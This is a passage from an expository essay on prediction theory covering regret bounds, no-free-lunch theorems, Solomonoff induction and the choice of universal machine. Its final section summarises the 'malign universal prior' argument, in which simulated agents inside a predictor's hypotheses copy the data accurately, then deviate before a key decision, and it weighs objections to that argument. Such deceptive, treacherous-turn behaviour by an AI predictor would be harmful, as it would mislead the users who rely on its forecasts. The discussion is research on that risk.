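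Merhav and Feder also criticise the bounds for depending on the number of experts and not on how much they differ. If 100 experts always agree, following them produces no regret, but the general bound for 10,000 rounds is still 152. The forecaster also normally has to run every expert in every round, which may be too slow if there are millions.

Another limitation is that regret compares the forecaster with a single expert over the entire sequence. If one expert is perfect in the first half and another in the second, both may have mediocre totals. Littlestone and Warmuth deal with this by never letting an expert's weight fall below a small share of the total, so that the weight can recover quickly. If the sequence is divided into *s* stretches, the number of mistakes is then at most a constant times the sum of *s* log *N* and the mistakes of the best expert in each stretch. The forecaster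 doesn't need to know when the stretches begin or end.

The most serious limitation of regret for an agent is that it treats outcomes as fixed, even when they depend on the agent's actions. Suppose two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. If an opponent copies the agent's previous move, an agent that always defects earns about 1 per round and has no regret, because cooperating against the same defections would have earned less. Yet an agent that always cooperated would have earned 3 per round, because the opponent would have copied its cooperation.

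## The uniform prior: no-free-lunch theorems

Regret bounds need no prior because they compare a forecaster only with the experts on its list. Someone with no reason to favour any expert might instead average over every possible sequence or function with equal weight. Under this uniform prior, all learning methods have the same expected error on cases they haven't seen. David Wolpert published the best-known results of this kind, called no-free-lunch theorems, in the 1990s, some with William Macready.

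### Three points and eight functions

Suppose three points, A, B and C, each have a label of 0 or 1. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C. There are eight possible functions from points to labels. The table shows how three learners perform on all eight. "Copy" predicts that C has the same label as B, "Opposite" predicts the other label, and "Always 0" predicts 0 regardless of the data.

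| A | B | C | Copy | Opposite | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong | right |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong | right |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong | wrong |

Each learner is right four times. The rows form pairs that agree on A and B but differ on C. A learner can't tell the two rows of a pair apart, so it makes the same prediction for both and is right in exactly one.

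The methods tie on the whole distribution of errors, as well as on the average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, imagine someone who predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 ways of basing each prediction on the previous mornings. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two in another three, and three in the remaining one.

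### The theorem for supervised learning

In supervised learning, a learner receives examples with their correct labels and then labels new cases. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a simple version of Wolpert's theorem. There is a finite set of points and a finite set *Y* of possible labels, and the learner knows the labels of some of the points. If every function from points to labels is equally probable, then for every learner

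expected share of errors on unseen points = 1 − 1/|*Y*|,

where |*Y*| is the number of labels. This is 50% for two labels and 90% for the ten handwritten digits, the same as for random guessing. The proof generalises the pairing of rows. Whatever labels the learner has seen, the functions that agree with them divide equally among the |*Y*| possible labels of any unseen point.

The theorem counts errors only on unseen points. If it also counted errors on the training points, a learner that memorised their labels would beat one that contradicted them. The theorem also requires that the choice of training examples not depend on the labels of the unseen points. A teacher who showed the learner every point whose label is 1 would reveal that all the others have label 0.

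The theorem also depends on the loss function. It holds if every mistake incurs the same loss, but not for squared error with fractional predictions. Squared error penalizes large errors disproportionately, so under the uniform prior a learner that always predicts 1/2 does better on average than one that always predicts 0, even though neither can learn anything.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies the theorem to cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms. The user trains each candidate on part of the data, tests it on the rest, and picks the one with the fewest errors. Anti-cross-validation does the same but picks the one with the most errors. Both are fixed rules for turning training data into predictions, so by the theorem they have the same expected error on unseen points. Wolpert concedes that it is hard to construct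 functions on which anti-cross-validation does better, and that hardly any scientist would use it. The preference for cross-validation must therefore correspond to some prior over functions, but nobody has managed to write that prior down.

### The theorem for optimisation

Wolpert and Macready's 1997 theorem concerns algorithms that search for a point where a function has a high or low value. The algorithm evaluates one point at a time and may use all earlier results to choose the next. Averaged over all functions from a finite set of points to a finite set of values, the probability of observing any given list of values is the same for every algorithm. All algorithms therefore perform equally well on average, by any measure that depends only on the values observed. For example, an algorithm that always moves uphill finds low values as quickly, on average, as one that always moves downhill.

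The theorem assumes that the algorithm never evaluates the same point twice, or that repeats are not counted. It also ignores the time the algorithm spends choosing points. The proof is then short, because under the uniform prior the value at a new point is a fresh random draw whichever point the algorithm picks.

The theorem also holds for some non-uniform priors. Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint proved that all algorithms perform equally well on all measures if and only if any two functions with the same values in a different arrangement are equally probable, a result cited in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016). For example, suppose the only possible functions are 1 at a single point, the needle, and 0 everywhere else. If the needle is equally likely to be at any of *N* points, every algorithm needs (*N* + 1)/2 evaluations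 on average to find it, or about 500,000 for a million points. A prior that favours smooth functions usually violates the condition, because rearranging the values of a smooth function usually makes it jagged.

### What a uniform prior implies

A uniform prior implies that past labels carry no information about future ones, although it may look like a neutral expression of ignorance. After a million ones in a row, the next label is still 1 with probability one half. Schurz (2020), in *Meta-Induction*, credits this observation to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and describes Wolpert's theorem as a generalisation of it. Lattimore and Hutter remark that someone with this prior who had seen a blue sky for 1,000 years would think a green sky just as likely as a blue one tomorrow. For Sterkenburg and Grünwald, adopting the prior amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising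 that all learners perform equally well under it.

The uniform prior also implies some strong predictions. For 10,000 binary labels, it gives a probability above 99.99% that between 48% and 52% of them are ones, although someone who knew nothing about the labels would be unlikely to bet at those odds. It also gives a probability above 99.9% that the labels have almost no pattern, because fewer than 1 string in 1,000 has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself.

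Laplace's rule for predicting bits also comes from a uniform prior, but one over the possible shares of ones rather than over sequences. After a million ones in a row, the rule gives a probability of 1,000,001/1,000,002 that the next bit is 1. As with the payoff table in the first section, the result depends on which possibilities the analyst gives equal weight.

Wolpert replies that he isn't recommending the uniform prior and that the theorems only use it to compare totals. If one learner beats another on some functions, the other must beat it by the same total on the rest. Knowing that the real world isn't uniform therefore doesn't help anyone choose a learner unless they also know how it differs from uniform. Wolpert adds a version that averages over all possible priors. If one learner does better than another under some priors, it does correspondingly worse under the others.

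Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, objects that this version still assumes a uniform prior. For a single bit, averaging evenly over every probability from 0 to 1 gives a probability of one half. Schurz is mathematically right, provided the average for longer sequences covers every distribution over them. Averaging evenly over coins of different bias would instead give Laplace's rule, which does learn from past outcomes. But Wolpert's practical point still holds, because anyone who rejects the uniform prior has to defend another one.

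### Belot: comparing successes and failures without a prior

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, reaches a similar conclusion without averaging. A method receives the bits of an infinite sequence one at a time and predicts each bit before it appears. Belot compares the set of sequences on which the method succeeds with the set on which it fails.

Suppose first that a method succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes. After its last mistake, every bit matches its prediction, so the bits up to that point determine the whole sequence. Finite strings are countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The method therefore succeeds on only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. For example, the method that always predicts 1 succeeds only on sequences with finitely many zeros.

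A more lenient criterion requires only that the share of mistakes shrinks to zero. "Always 1" then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, because the bits at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on can be anything if all the other bits are 1. Belot shows that the sequences on which a method succeeds still form a meagre set, meaning one that is negligible in the topological sense. Suppose two players build a sequence by taking turns to add any finite number of bits, and the second player tries to keep the result out of a given set. The set is meagre exactly when the second player has a winning strategy. Here the second player can win by adding, on every turn, enough bits that the method gets wrong to make at least half of its predictions so far mistakes, which prevents the share of mistakes from shrinking to zero.

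There is also no best method. Every method has what Belot calls an evil twin, which always predicts the opposite and succeeds on entirely different sequences. Given any method and any countable list of further sequences, some other method succeeds on everything the first does and on the whole list. Belot proves similar results for methods that forecast probabilities and for computable methods that predict computable sequences.

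These theorems avoid the choice of a prior by using a topological notion of size, which can differ sharply from probability. Sequences in which the share of ones tends to one half also form a meagre set, since the second player can keep adding long runs of ones, yet a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1. A countable set can also have probability 1, as it does under a prior that puts all its weight on computable sequences. Belot's results show that no method works on most sequences in the topological sense, but they don't establish how likely a forecaster is to fail.

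### Free lunches under the universal distribution

Lattimore and Hutter replace the uniform prior with a version of the universal distribution, which gives more weight to functions with short descriptions. They first prove that this prior allows a "(possibly small) free lunch". With enough points, some learner that knows all but a fixed number of the binary labels has an expected error below one half. The function that is 1 everywhere keeps a fixed share of the prior regardless of the number of points, so a learner that has seen only ones does better to predict 1. They call this result extremely weak.

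Their main result is much stronger, but it concerns individual functions instead of an average. They study a learner that picks the simplest function consistent with the training labels. If there are *n* points, the learner knows a small fraction θ of the labels, and the true function has a complexity of *K* bits, then

share of errors on unseen points ≤ about 2*K*/(*n*θ).

For a function of 500 bits on a million points, with 10% of the labels known, the bound is about 1%, ignoring some constants. With only 10,000 points it is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Most functions have a complexity of about *n* bits, so the bound is useless for them however many points there are.

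The bound also requires well-chosen training data. Suppose the points are the 16 strings of four bits and each string's label is its first bit. A learner that sees only the eight strings beginning with 0 will probably conclude that every label is 0 and be wrong on the other eight. Choosing the training points at random almost always avoids this.

Wolpert replies that Lattimore and Hutter simply assume a particular prior, which is consistent with the theorem. They agree that preferring simple functions is a bias, but argue that it favours no particular kind of structure. The disagreement is therefore about whether this prior should be the default. The universal distribution also has problems, including that their learner is not computable.

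For optimisation the gain is smaller. Everitt and colleagues show that, under the universal distribution, some optimisers do better than others if the set of points is large enough. A needle at the first of a million points has a short description, while a needle at a typical point takes about 20 more bits to describe, so an optimiser can gain by checking easily described points first. But the expected number of evaluations needed to find a maximum still grows in proportion to the number of points, even for an optimiser that no computer could run. This is because the universal distribution dominates the prior that puts a needle at a random point, and under that prior every optimiser has to check about half the points on average. No optimiser can therefore beat random search by more than a constant factor.

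That factor could still be enormous. Everitt and colleagues note that for an optimiser with a 100-bit description, the result might guarantee only that it must check a fraction of around 2^(−100) of the points. For a billion points, this is far less than one evaluation, so the result sets no practical limit.

Needles are also a reason that simplicity helps learners more than optimisers. A learner that labels every point 0 is wrong about at most one point in a million, but an optimiser has to find that point.

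### Evidence from real data and neural networks

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity...*, tested whether real data look like draws from a uniform prior. They compressed Amazon reviews to 393.2 MB and recorded speech to 8.36 GB, including the decompression program. If the data were uniformly random, the probability of compressing them this far would be below 10^(−1,292,913,987) for the reviews and lower still for the speech. Randomly shuffling the data before compression increased the compressed sizes to 836.7 MB and 9.69 GB, so the order of the data, not wasteful file formats, accounted for much of the saving.

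Wolpert's theorem for supervised learning, however, assumes uniformly random labels, not uniformly random inputs. In a more relevant experiment, Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of image collections and of tables from various fields. They counted the bits needed for the network, for the code to run it, and for correcting its predictions. For most of the tables, the total was well below the number of bits needed to store the labels directly, and the image labels compressed too. Such compression would be nearly impossible with random labels. Goldblum and colleagues prove that no classifier of limited size can do noticeably better than chance on a large enough set of random labels.

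They also examined whether networks favour simple patterns outside the field they were designed for. They turned rows of tables on subjects such as airline delays into small images, with one pixel per entry, and trained an image-recognition network on them. The network predicted well even though neighbouring pixels had no meaningful relation. A bound based on the network's compressed size accounted for most of its accuracy.

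The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained GPT-2 models, whose weights are random, were very slightly biased toward repetition. Goldblum and colleagues measured the complexity of a 100-bit sequence by the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition. The average was 98.36 for random sequences, 98.00 for sequences from the smallest untrained GPT-2 and 60.81 for sequences from the same model after training. With 100,000 sequences from each source, the difference between the random and untrained-model sequences is statistically clear, but almost all of the bias toward repetition came from training on text.

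Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, provide better evidence that a preference for simple functions causes good predictions, because they varied its strength. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs and tested them on the other 64. Starting from more widely spread random weights weakened the preference, and the networks then made far more errors when the true function was simple. When the true function was very complex, all the networks did badly. A learner that picked at random among all functions that fit the training data did no better than chance. Averaged over all 2^128 possible target functions, the random learner and both kinds of network would have the same error on the test inputs, as Wolpert's theorem requires.

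The experiments are good evidence that many real problems share a structure that networks can exploit. But people usually collect data that they expect to learn from, and Goldblum and colleagues accept that their findings may not hold for every dataset. Predicting the structure of future datasets from past ones is also itself a learning problem. Wolpert illustrates this with two professors, Smith and Jones, who design search algorithms. Smith's algorithms have nearly always beaten Jones's, but under a uniform prior over the problems, this record gives no reason to expect Smith to win the next contest.

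### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald avoid this regress by not requiring a method to work from data alone. Many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a class of possible rules that the user supplies. The model contains the user's assumptions about the problem, and the algorithm is meant to do well relative to that model.

The simplest such algorithm picks the rule in the class that makes the fewest errors on the training data. If the class contains 1,000 rules and there are 10,000 training examples, then with probability at least 95% the chosen rule's error rate is within 5 percentage points of the best in the class. The examples must be independent draws from the same source as future cases, but that source can be anything. An algorithm that picked the rule with the *most* training errors would have no such guarantee. Sterkenburg and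 Grünwald defend cross-validation against anti-cross-validation in the same way. The guarantee doesn't contradict Wolpert's theorem, because with random labels all 1,000 rules are wrong about half the time, so any choice is close to the best.

Goldblum and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that choosing between algorithms can be automated. Even if someone uses 20,000 test cases to pick the best of 100 million models, its error rate on new cases will probably be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on the test cases.

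Wolpert objects that such guarantees normally count errors over all points, including those in the training data, and average over the training sets that a given function might produce. A user has one training set, doesn't know the function, and wants to predict unseen points. Wolpert argues that without a prior, the guarantees can't be converted into a probability of error on unseen points given that training set, however many unseen points there are. This is a good reason not to read them as a probability of success given the data, but it doesn't refute Sterkenburg and Grünwald, who claim only that the method does well relative to its model in repeated use.

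The user still has to choose the model. Sterkenburg (2024) argues in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that learning guarantees give a limited reason to prefer simple models. A model is simple in this sense if its rules can't produce every possible labelling of a large set of points. Simpler models have better guarantees, but they may leave out every rule that predicts well. A model containing all functions leaves nothing out but offers no useful guarantee, for the same reason that regret is useless when measured against a list of all predictors.

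### Why regret guarantees survive

Regret bounds hold on every sequence, even though all methods perform equally well on average under the uniform prior. Suppose Hedge predicts 10,000 bits using two experts, "Always 0" and "Always 1". Its expected regret is at most 59. A second method runs Hedge and predicts the opposite bit every time. Under the uniform prior, both methods make 5,000 errors on average.

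On a sequence of 10,000 ones, Hedge makes at most 59 errors in expectation and the contrarian makes at least 9,941, a difference of more than 9,800. On any sequence, at least one of the two experts is right at least half the time, so Hedge's expected errors never exceed 5,059 and the contrarian's never fall below 4,941. The contrarian can therefore beat Hedge by at most 118 expected errors. Their averages over all sequences are equal because the contrarian makes slightly fewer errors on a great many of them.

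An average-case criterion with a uniform prior ranks the two equally, while minimax regret ranks Hedge higher. Wolpert calls such asymmetries "head-to-head" distinctions and suggests they may one day justify the preference for cross-validation.

### Schurz's answer to Hume, and Wolpert's response

In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that nobody can justify expecting past patterns to continue, since it would be circular to point out that they have continued so far. Schurz, in *Inductive Scepticism and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, regards the no-free-lunch theorem as a mathematical proof of Hume's scepticism and uses regret bounds to answer it.

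Schurz proposes meta-induction, which weights all accessible prediction methods by their past success, much as Hedge does. In the long run, this does at least as well as the best accessible method in every possible world, so Schurz doesn't have to show that the world is regular. Since inductive methods have been the most successful so far, a forecaster using meta-induction would currently follow them. The argument avoids Hume's circle because a theorem, not past success itself, justifies relying on past success.

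According to Schurz, the uniform prior hides this advantage because it gives probability zero to the worlds where meta-induction beats inferior methods in the long run. There are uncountably many such worlds, and Schurz thinks a forecaster shouldn't rule them out in advance. Their number is a weak reason to care about them, since the failures in Belot's theorems are uncountable too. A better reason is that intelligent prediction can help only in these worlds. Meta-induction has some regret in the short run, which Schurz considers acceptable in return for high success in regular worlds and protection against large losses in hostile ones.

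Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts that meta-induction has a free lunch, but thinks it does little to justify science, because scientists compare only a few theories at a time and don't switch between them after every observation, as the regret bounds assume they do. Most of what people mean by induction also isn't step-by-step prediction. These are fair criticisms of the claim that meta-induction solves Hume's problem in general, but they don't refute the theorem.

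Wolpert also accuses Schurz of favouring a prior that is uniform over the share of ones, and says thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict it. Schurz says he never adopted this prior, and the regret bounds don't depend on any prior.

Finally, Wolpert compares meta-induction with a rival that always follows the method with the worst record. For every prior under which meta-induction does well, there is another under which the rival does equally well. Schurz agrees, but replies that the optimality theorem covers only methods whose predictions the forecaster can see. If the rival's predictions are available, meta-induction can add the rival to the methods it tracks and will learn to follow it wherever it does best. The theorem does not cover a better method that nobody has thought of yet.

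## Solomonoff's predictor: a prior that favours simple sequences

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor whose experts are all the methods a computer program can describe. Leonid Levin gave it a rigorous basis around 1970. The predictor gives more weight to sequences with short programs, and its total error stays finite whenever a program could calculate the source's probabilities.

### A machine fed with coin flips

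Suppose a machine reads bits generated by fair coin tosses and prints bits as it runs. Let *M*(*x*) be the probability that its output begins with the string *x*. After seeing *x*, the predictor assigns probability *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*) to the next bit being 1, where *x*1 is *x* followed by a 1.

| Input begins with | What the machine does | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | copies the remaining coin flips to its output | 1/2 |
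| 10 | prints zeros forever | 1/4 |
| 110 | prints ones forever | 1/8 |
| 111 | prints 01, then runs forever without printing anything else | 1/8 |

The output begins with four zeros if the machine copies four tails or prints zeros forever, so *M*(0000) = 1/2 × 1/16 + 1/4 = 9/32. The probability of five zeros is 17/64. The predictor therefore gives another zero a probability of 17/18, or 94%, after four zeros and 99.9% after ten.

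Solomonoff's predictor uses a universal machine, which can run any program. When the machine's input is a series of coin flips, a given program of ℓ bits appears at the start with probability 2^(−ℓ). *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) defines *M(x)* as the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over the minimal programs whose output begins with *x*, so short programs contribute most. A program is minimal if no shorter beginning of it produces *x*.

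*M(x)* also counts programs that continue printing after *x*, unlike the universal distribution in the earlier sections. The program "print zeros forever" therefore contributes the same weight to every string of zeros, whatever its length.

The predictor's probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than one. On the toy machine, *M*(01) is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, but *M*(010) and *M*(011) are 1/16 each. After 01, the predictor therefore gives each bit a probability of 1/4, and the remaining 1/2 is the probability that the machine has stalled. On a universal machine, no general test can identify the programs that stall, so nobody can remove them all. Mathematicians call a distribution with this shortfall a semimeasure.

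Rescaling the two probabilities to add up to one introduces other theoretical weaknesses, according to Hutter and colleagues. Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the world ends. Sterkenburg (2026) objects in *Solomonoff Induction* that the binary sequence could encode such an ending like any other event, and regards the missing probability mainly as a formal necessity.

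### The same predictor as a mixture

The toy machine is also a mixture of experts, with weight 1/2 on a fair coin, 1/4 on "Always 0", 1/8 on "Always 1" and 1/8 on an expert that stops after 01. A universal machine is a larger mixture of the same kind. It reads a header that identifies another machine, then runs that machine on the remaining coin flips. A header of ℓ bits gives its machine a weight of 2^(−ℓ).

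This leads to the second definition. List all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν₁, ν₂, …, choose computable positive weights *wᵢ* with a total of at most 1, and predict with

*M(x)* = *w*₁ν₁*(x)* + *w*₂ν₂*(x)* + …

The two definitions produce exactly the same class of predictors, so any predictor defined by a universal machine can also be defined by some choice of weights, and vice versa.

The mixture includes semimeasures as well as true probability distributions because no program can list all the computable distributions and nothing else. To do so, it would have to determine which candidates stall. A program can, however, list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, and their mixture is itself one of them.

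### A finite total error

Suppose the data come from a computable distribution μ whose shortest program has *K* bits. The main guarantee then follows from dominance in four steps.

1. The mixture contains μ with a weight of about 2^(−*K*), so *M(x)* ≥ 2^(−*K*) μ*(x)* for every string *x*.
2. Taking logarithms gives ln(μ*(x)*/*M(x)*) ≤ *K* ln 2, which is the mixture inequality for the expert μ.
3. Average this over strings of length *n* drawn from μ. Because the probabilities of successive bits multiply, the average is a sum with one term for each bit.
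4. Each term is at least twice the expected squared difference between the predictor's probability for a 0 and the true one. Twice the total squared error is therefore at most *K* ln 2.

The bound doesn't depend on *n*, so it covers the infinite future:

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × *K* ≈ 0.35*K*.

For *K* = 100 bits, the total is at most 35, so the predictor's probability can be wrong by 0.5 or more in at most about 139 rounds on average, however long the sequence is. If the source is deterministic, a stronger result follows from step 1. *M* never falls below 2^(−100) on the true sequence, so the predictor can give the correct next bit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times. This bound is similar to the limit of log₂ *N* mistakes for the method of eliminating wrong experts, with *K* in place of log₂ *N*.

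On a sequence of zeros, the toy predictor's probabilities for the next zero are 5/8, 3/5, 5/6, 9/10, 17/18 and so on. The squared errors add up to about 0.34. "Always 0" has a weight of 1/4, or two bits, so the bound on this sum is 0.69.

Error here means the distance between the predicted probability and the true one, not the number of wrong guesses. If the source is a fair coin, the predictor's probabilities approach one half, but about half of its guesses are still wrong.

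The bound also doesn't determine when the errors happen. Suppose a source picks 1,000 random bits and then repeats them forever. Before the sequence begins, its shortest description takes more than 1,000 bits. After the first repetition, the data contain the block, so describing the rest takes only an instruction to keep repeating it. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* makes this precise by bounding the future loss using, roughly, the complexity of the source given the data so far.

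The predictor converges to the true probabilities with probability 1, which still allows exceptions. In *On the Convergence of Universal Semimeasures*, Hutter and Muchnik construct a version of the predictor that fails to converge on a particular sequence, even though that sequence passes every computable test of whether it is typical of its source.

### Computable sources and unlimited time

The guarantee assumes that a program can calculate the source's probabilities. This is a very broad form of realizability, but it is still an assumption about the world. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that, as far as he knew, nature doesn't share statisticians' computational limits. Sterkenburg considers it hard to judge whether every source we could encounter is computable.

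A weaker guarantee still holds if the assumption is false. On every sequence, the logarithmic loss of Solomonoff's predictor exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most about the length in bits of the computable predictor's shortest program. For example, suppose a coin's bias is an uncomputable number. The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator is computable and has small regret on the coin's flips, and the regret of Solomonoff's predictor is larger by at most a constant.

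The bound also ignores computing time. Suppose a cryptographic generator has a program of 10,000 bits and starts from a secret seed of 128 bits. Its output looks random to every practical method, so a practical predictor has a squared error of about 0.25 on every bit. Solomonoff's predictor effectively tries every seed, with no limit on computing time, and its total squared error is at most about 3,500. The bound is therefore a poor guide to what a real learner can achieve. The exact sum is incomputable in any case.

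### The choice of universal machine

The predictor, like Kolmogorov complexity, depends on the choice of universal machine. By the invariance theorem, switching from machine U to machine V adds at most the length of a translator between them to *K* in the error bound. With a 1,000-bit translator, the bound on the total squared error rises by at most about 347.

That matters little for a billion observations, but it can make the bound useless for a few hundred. With the same translator, a hypothesis can have 2^1000 (about 10^301) times less weight on V than on U. If a rival hypothesis has the same weight on both machines, the prior odds between the two change by that factor.

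Even a one-bit translator can reverse a prediction. Suppose an ordinary machine gives "zeros forever" a weight of 2^(−10). A modified machine prints a million zeros followed by ones if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise runs the ordinary machine on the remaining bits. "Zeros forever" now has a weight of 2^(−11), while the sequence that switches to ones has a weight of at least 1/2. After a million zeros, if we ignore other hypotheses, the modified predictor gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 that the next bit is a one, whereas the ordinary predictor would give a high probability to another zero.

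If the zeros continue, the modified predictor loses about 11 bits in total, only one more than the ordinary predictor. But about ten of those bits come from a single prediction. The invariance theorem limits the total loss, but it doesn't stop most of that loss from falling on one prediction, which matters if an important decision depends on that prediction.

Sterkenburg notes that the predictions of two fixed machines converge with probability 1 as data from a computable source accumulate. But if the data are fixed first, someone can then choose two machines to give any ratio between their probabilities. Choosing a machine is equivalent to choosing a computable set of weights, so it is much like choosing an ordinary subjective prior.

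Restricting the choice to simple or natural machines doesn't settle it, because a machine's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), the physicist Markus Müller tried to avoid this problem, starting from the idea that unnatural machines should be hard for other machines to imitate. In the model, each machine receives random input that may cause it to imitate another, which receives random input in turn. If the share of time spent on each machine settled to a fixed value, those shares would provide weights that favoured no machine in advance.

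Müller proved that no such stable distribution exists on the set of all machines, and argued that other attempts to remove the dependence would fail too. Restricting the set of machines can help, but then someone has to justify the restriction. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter still called the choice of machine "a big open question". For agents that act, not even an invariance theorem is known.

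### Does the predictor justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring simple explanations. Hutter and colleagues present Solomonoff's prior as combining this principle with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that is consistent with the data. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, write that Solomonoff "successfully invented a 'perfect' theory of induction". This suggests an argument for the razor. The predictor favours simple sequences and learns to predict every computable source, so favouring simplicity leads to good predictions.

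Sterkenburg answers that the predictor's convergence doesn't depend on its preference for simple sequences. The predictor converges because its mixture dominates every computable distribution, and dominance requires only that each has a positive weight. If the simplest hypothesis and a very complicated one swapped weights, the predictor would still converge on every computable source.

The formula that rewards short programs isn't essential either. Generating the input with a biased coin instead of a fair one gives the same class of predictors, but a program's length then no longer determines its weight. If 90% of the flips are ones, a program of 40 ones has a probability of about 1.5%, while a program of five zeros has only 0.001%. In earlier work, Sterkenburg concluded that the supposed preference for simplicity is really the assumption that the source is computable.

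Defenders reasonably answer that simplicity weights are the best available hedge. If we number the hypotheses and give hypothesis *i* a weight of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), then hypothesis number 2^1000 has a regret allowance of 2,000 bits. Weights based on Kolmogorov complexity reduce this to a few dozen bits, because a short program can print the number 2^1000. By dominance, no computable set of weights can exceed the complexity weights by more than a constant factor on any hypothesis. Hutter and colleagues add that several very different definitions lead to the same universal distribution, which mathematicians usually take as a sign that an object is important.

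Vitányi and Li also prove that compressing the data is almost always the best strategy for prediction, though they distinguish this from trusting the single best explanation. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 1/3 or 2/3, and the first is twice as likely to be true. The more likely hypothesis gives heads a probability of 1/3, but the best prediction averages the two, weighted by their probabilities, and gives 4/9. Solomonoff's predictor likewise averages over programs instead of choosing the shortest.

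Sterkenburg seems right that none of this is evidence that the world is simple. The error bound is smaller for simple sources because the prior gives them more weight, and it would be smaller for complicated ones if the prior favoured those. But the defenders have a good case for using simplicity weights when nobody knows which hypothesis is true, since the constants in the bound matter when data is limited.

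The advice is still incomplete without a choice of description language. Every computable predictor corresponds to some code in which the sequences it favours have short descriptions, so any of them can be described as preferring simplicity. Sterkenburg therefore thinks that results such as those of Mingard and colleagues on neural networks are interesting evidence about one particular bias, but that comparing it with Solomonoff's prior doesn't help explain why it works.

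### The argument that the prior is malign

The modified machine above gives a misleading prediction because someone designed it to. In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that an ordinary machine could also give misleading predictions. Some programs in the mixture simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings in those universes might deliberately influence the predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail.

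1. The prior ignores running time, so a short program can simulate a universe for as long as it takes intelligent life to evolve. One candidate is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, which takes between 6 and 96 bytes to program, depending on the language.
2. The program also needs a rule for producing output, such as reading one cell at regular intervals. Beings who understood the laws of their universe could work out which output rules are simplest and take control of the cells involved.
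3. They could then use those cells to reproduce the data that someone elsewhere is trying to predict. While they do this accurately, the program that contains them keeps its weight.
4. Just before an important decision, they could change the output to influence that decision.

This program competes with the intended explanation, which has to specify our universe and then locate, for example, one particular camera in it. Xu guesses that a universe with such beings takes 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify, while the data that identify an important decision contain at least a million bytes. The beings could also concentrate on the machines that give their own universe a high weight, which Xu puts at between one in a million and one in a billion, and on the one decision in 1,000 that matters. Together these would give their program an advantage of 30 to 40 bits. If it were even 10 bits ahead of the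 intended program overall, the predictor would favour it by about 1,000 to 1. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, so the calculation shows only that the problem is conceivable.

The error bound still applies if the true source is computable. When the beings' output differs from the data, their program loses its weight, so they can't cause many errors. One commenter on Xu's post argued that enough data would therefore remove their influence. Another replied that they could wait for a decision whose result the user never gets to check. As in the example with a million zeros, the bound limits the total error but not when it occurs.

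Xu argues that a program that predicts accurately and then deviates need not be longer than one that just predicts accurately, because the deviation follows from the beings' own reasoning and takes no extra bits to specify. This holds only if specifying their universe and its output rule takes no more bits than specifying the intended explanation.

A more serious objection is that the beings couldn't know where their output comes from. Michael Cohen's *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* points out that they can't tell from inside the simulation what the program prints. Even a small machine with 80 output instructions, each printing a 0, a 1 or nothing, has 3^80 possible arrangements. In Cohen's view, beings with no information about the arrangement can only guess, however intelligent they are.

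In the comments, Christiano answered that they could control many possible outputs at once and ignore those beyond their control. They might build enormous structures, or produce particles with unprecedented energies, that many simple output rules would pick up. Very few rules would read the data from one ordinary camera on Earth, so the intended explanation also needs many bits to specify its output rule. Comparing the two explanations this way seems right, but neither side has done the calculation for a realistic machine.

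Another objection, which the blogger nostalgebraist raises in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that beings inside a computable universe can't compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who uses it exactly. A reply to that post argues that they wouldn't need to, because understanding a predictor well enough to influence it can take much less computation than running it. That is often true of ordinary algorithms, but it doesn't show how well anyone could anticipate an incomputable one.

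Different groups of beings might also push the predictions in opposite directions. Xu doubts that their influence would cancel out, because weights fall exponentially with complexity and one simple universe might have most of the influence over a given decision. If 100 universes had equal influence, each could act with a probability of 1%, which would avoid most conflicts. Predicting decisions in other universes would take a lot of resources, but Xu thinks it might be worthwhile if the beings could influence many universes.

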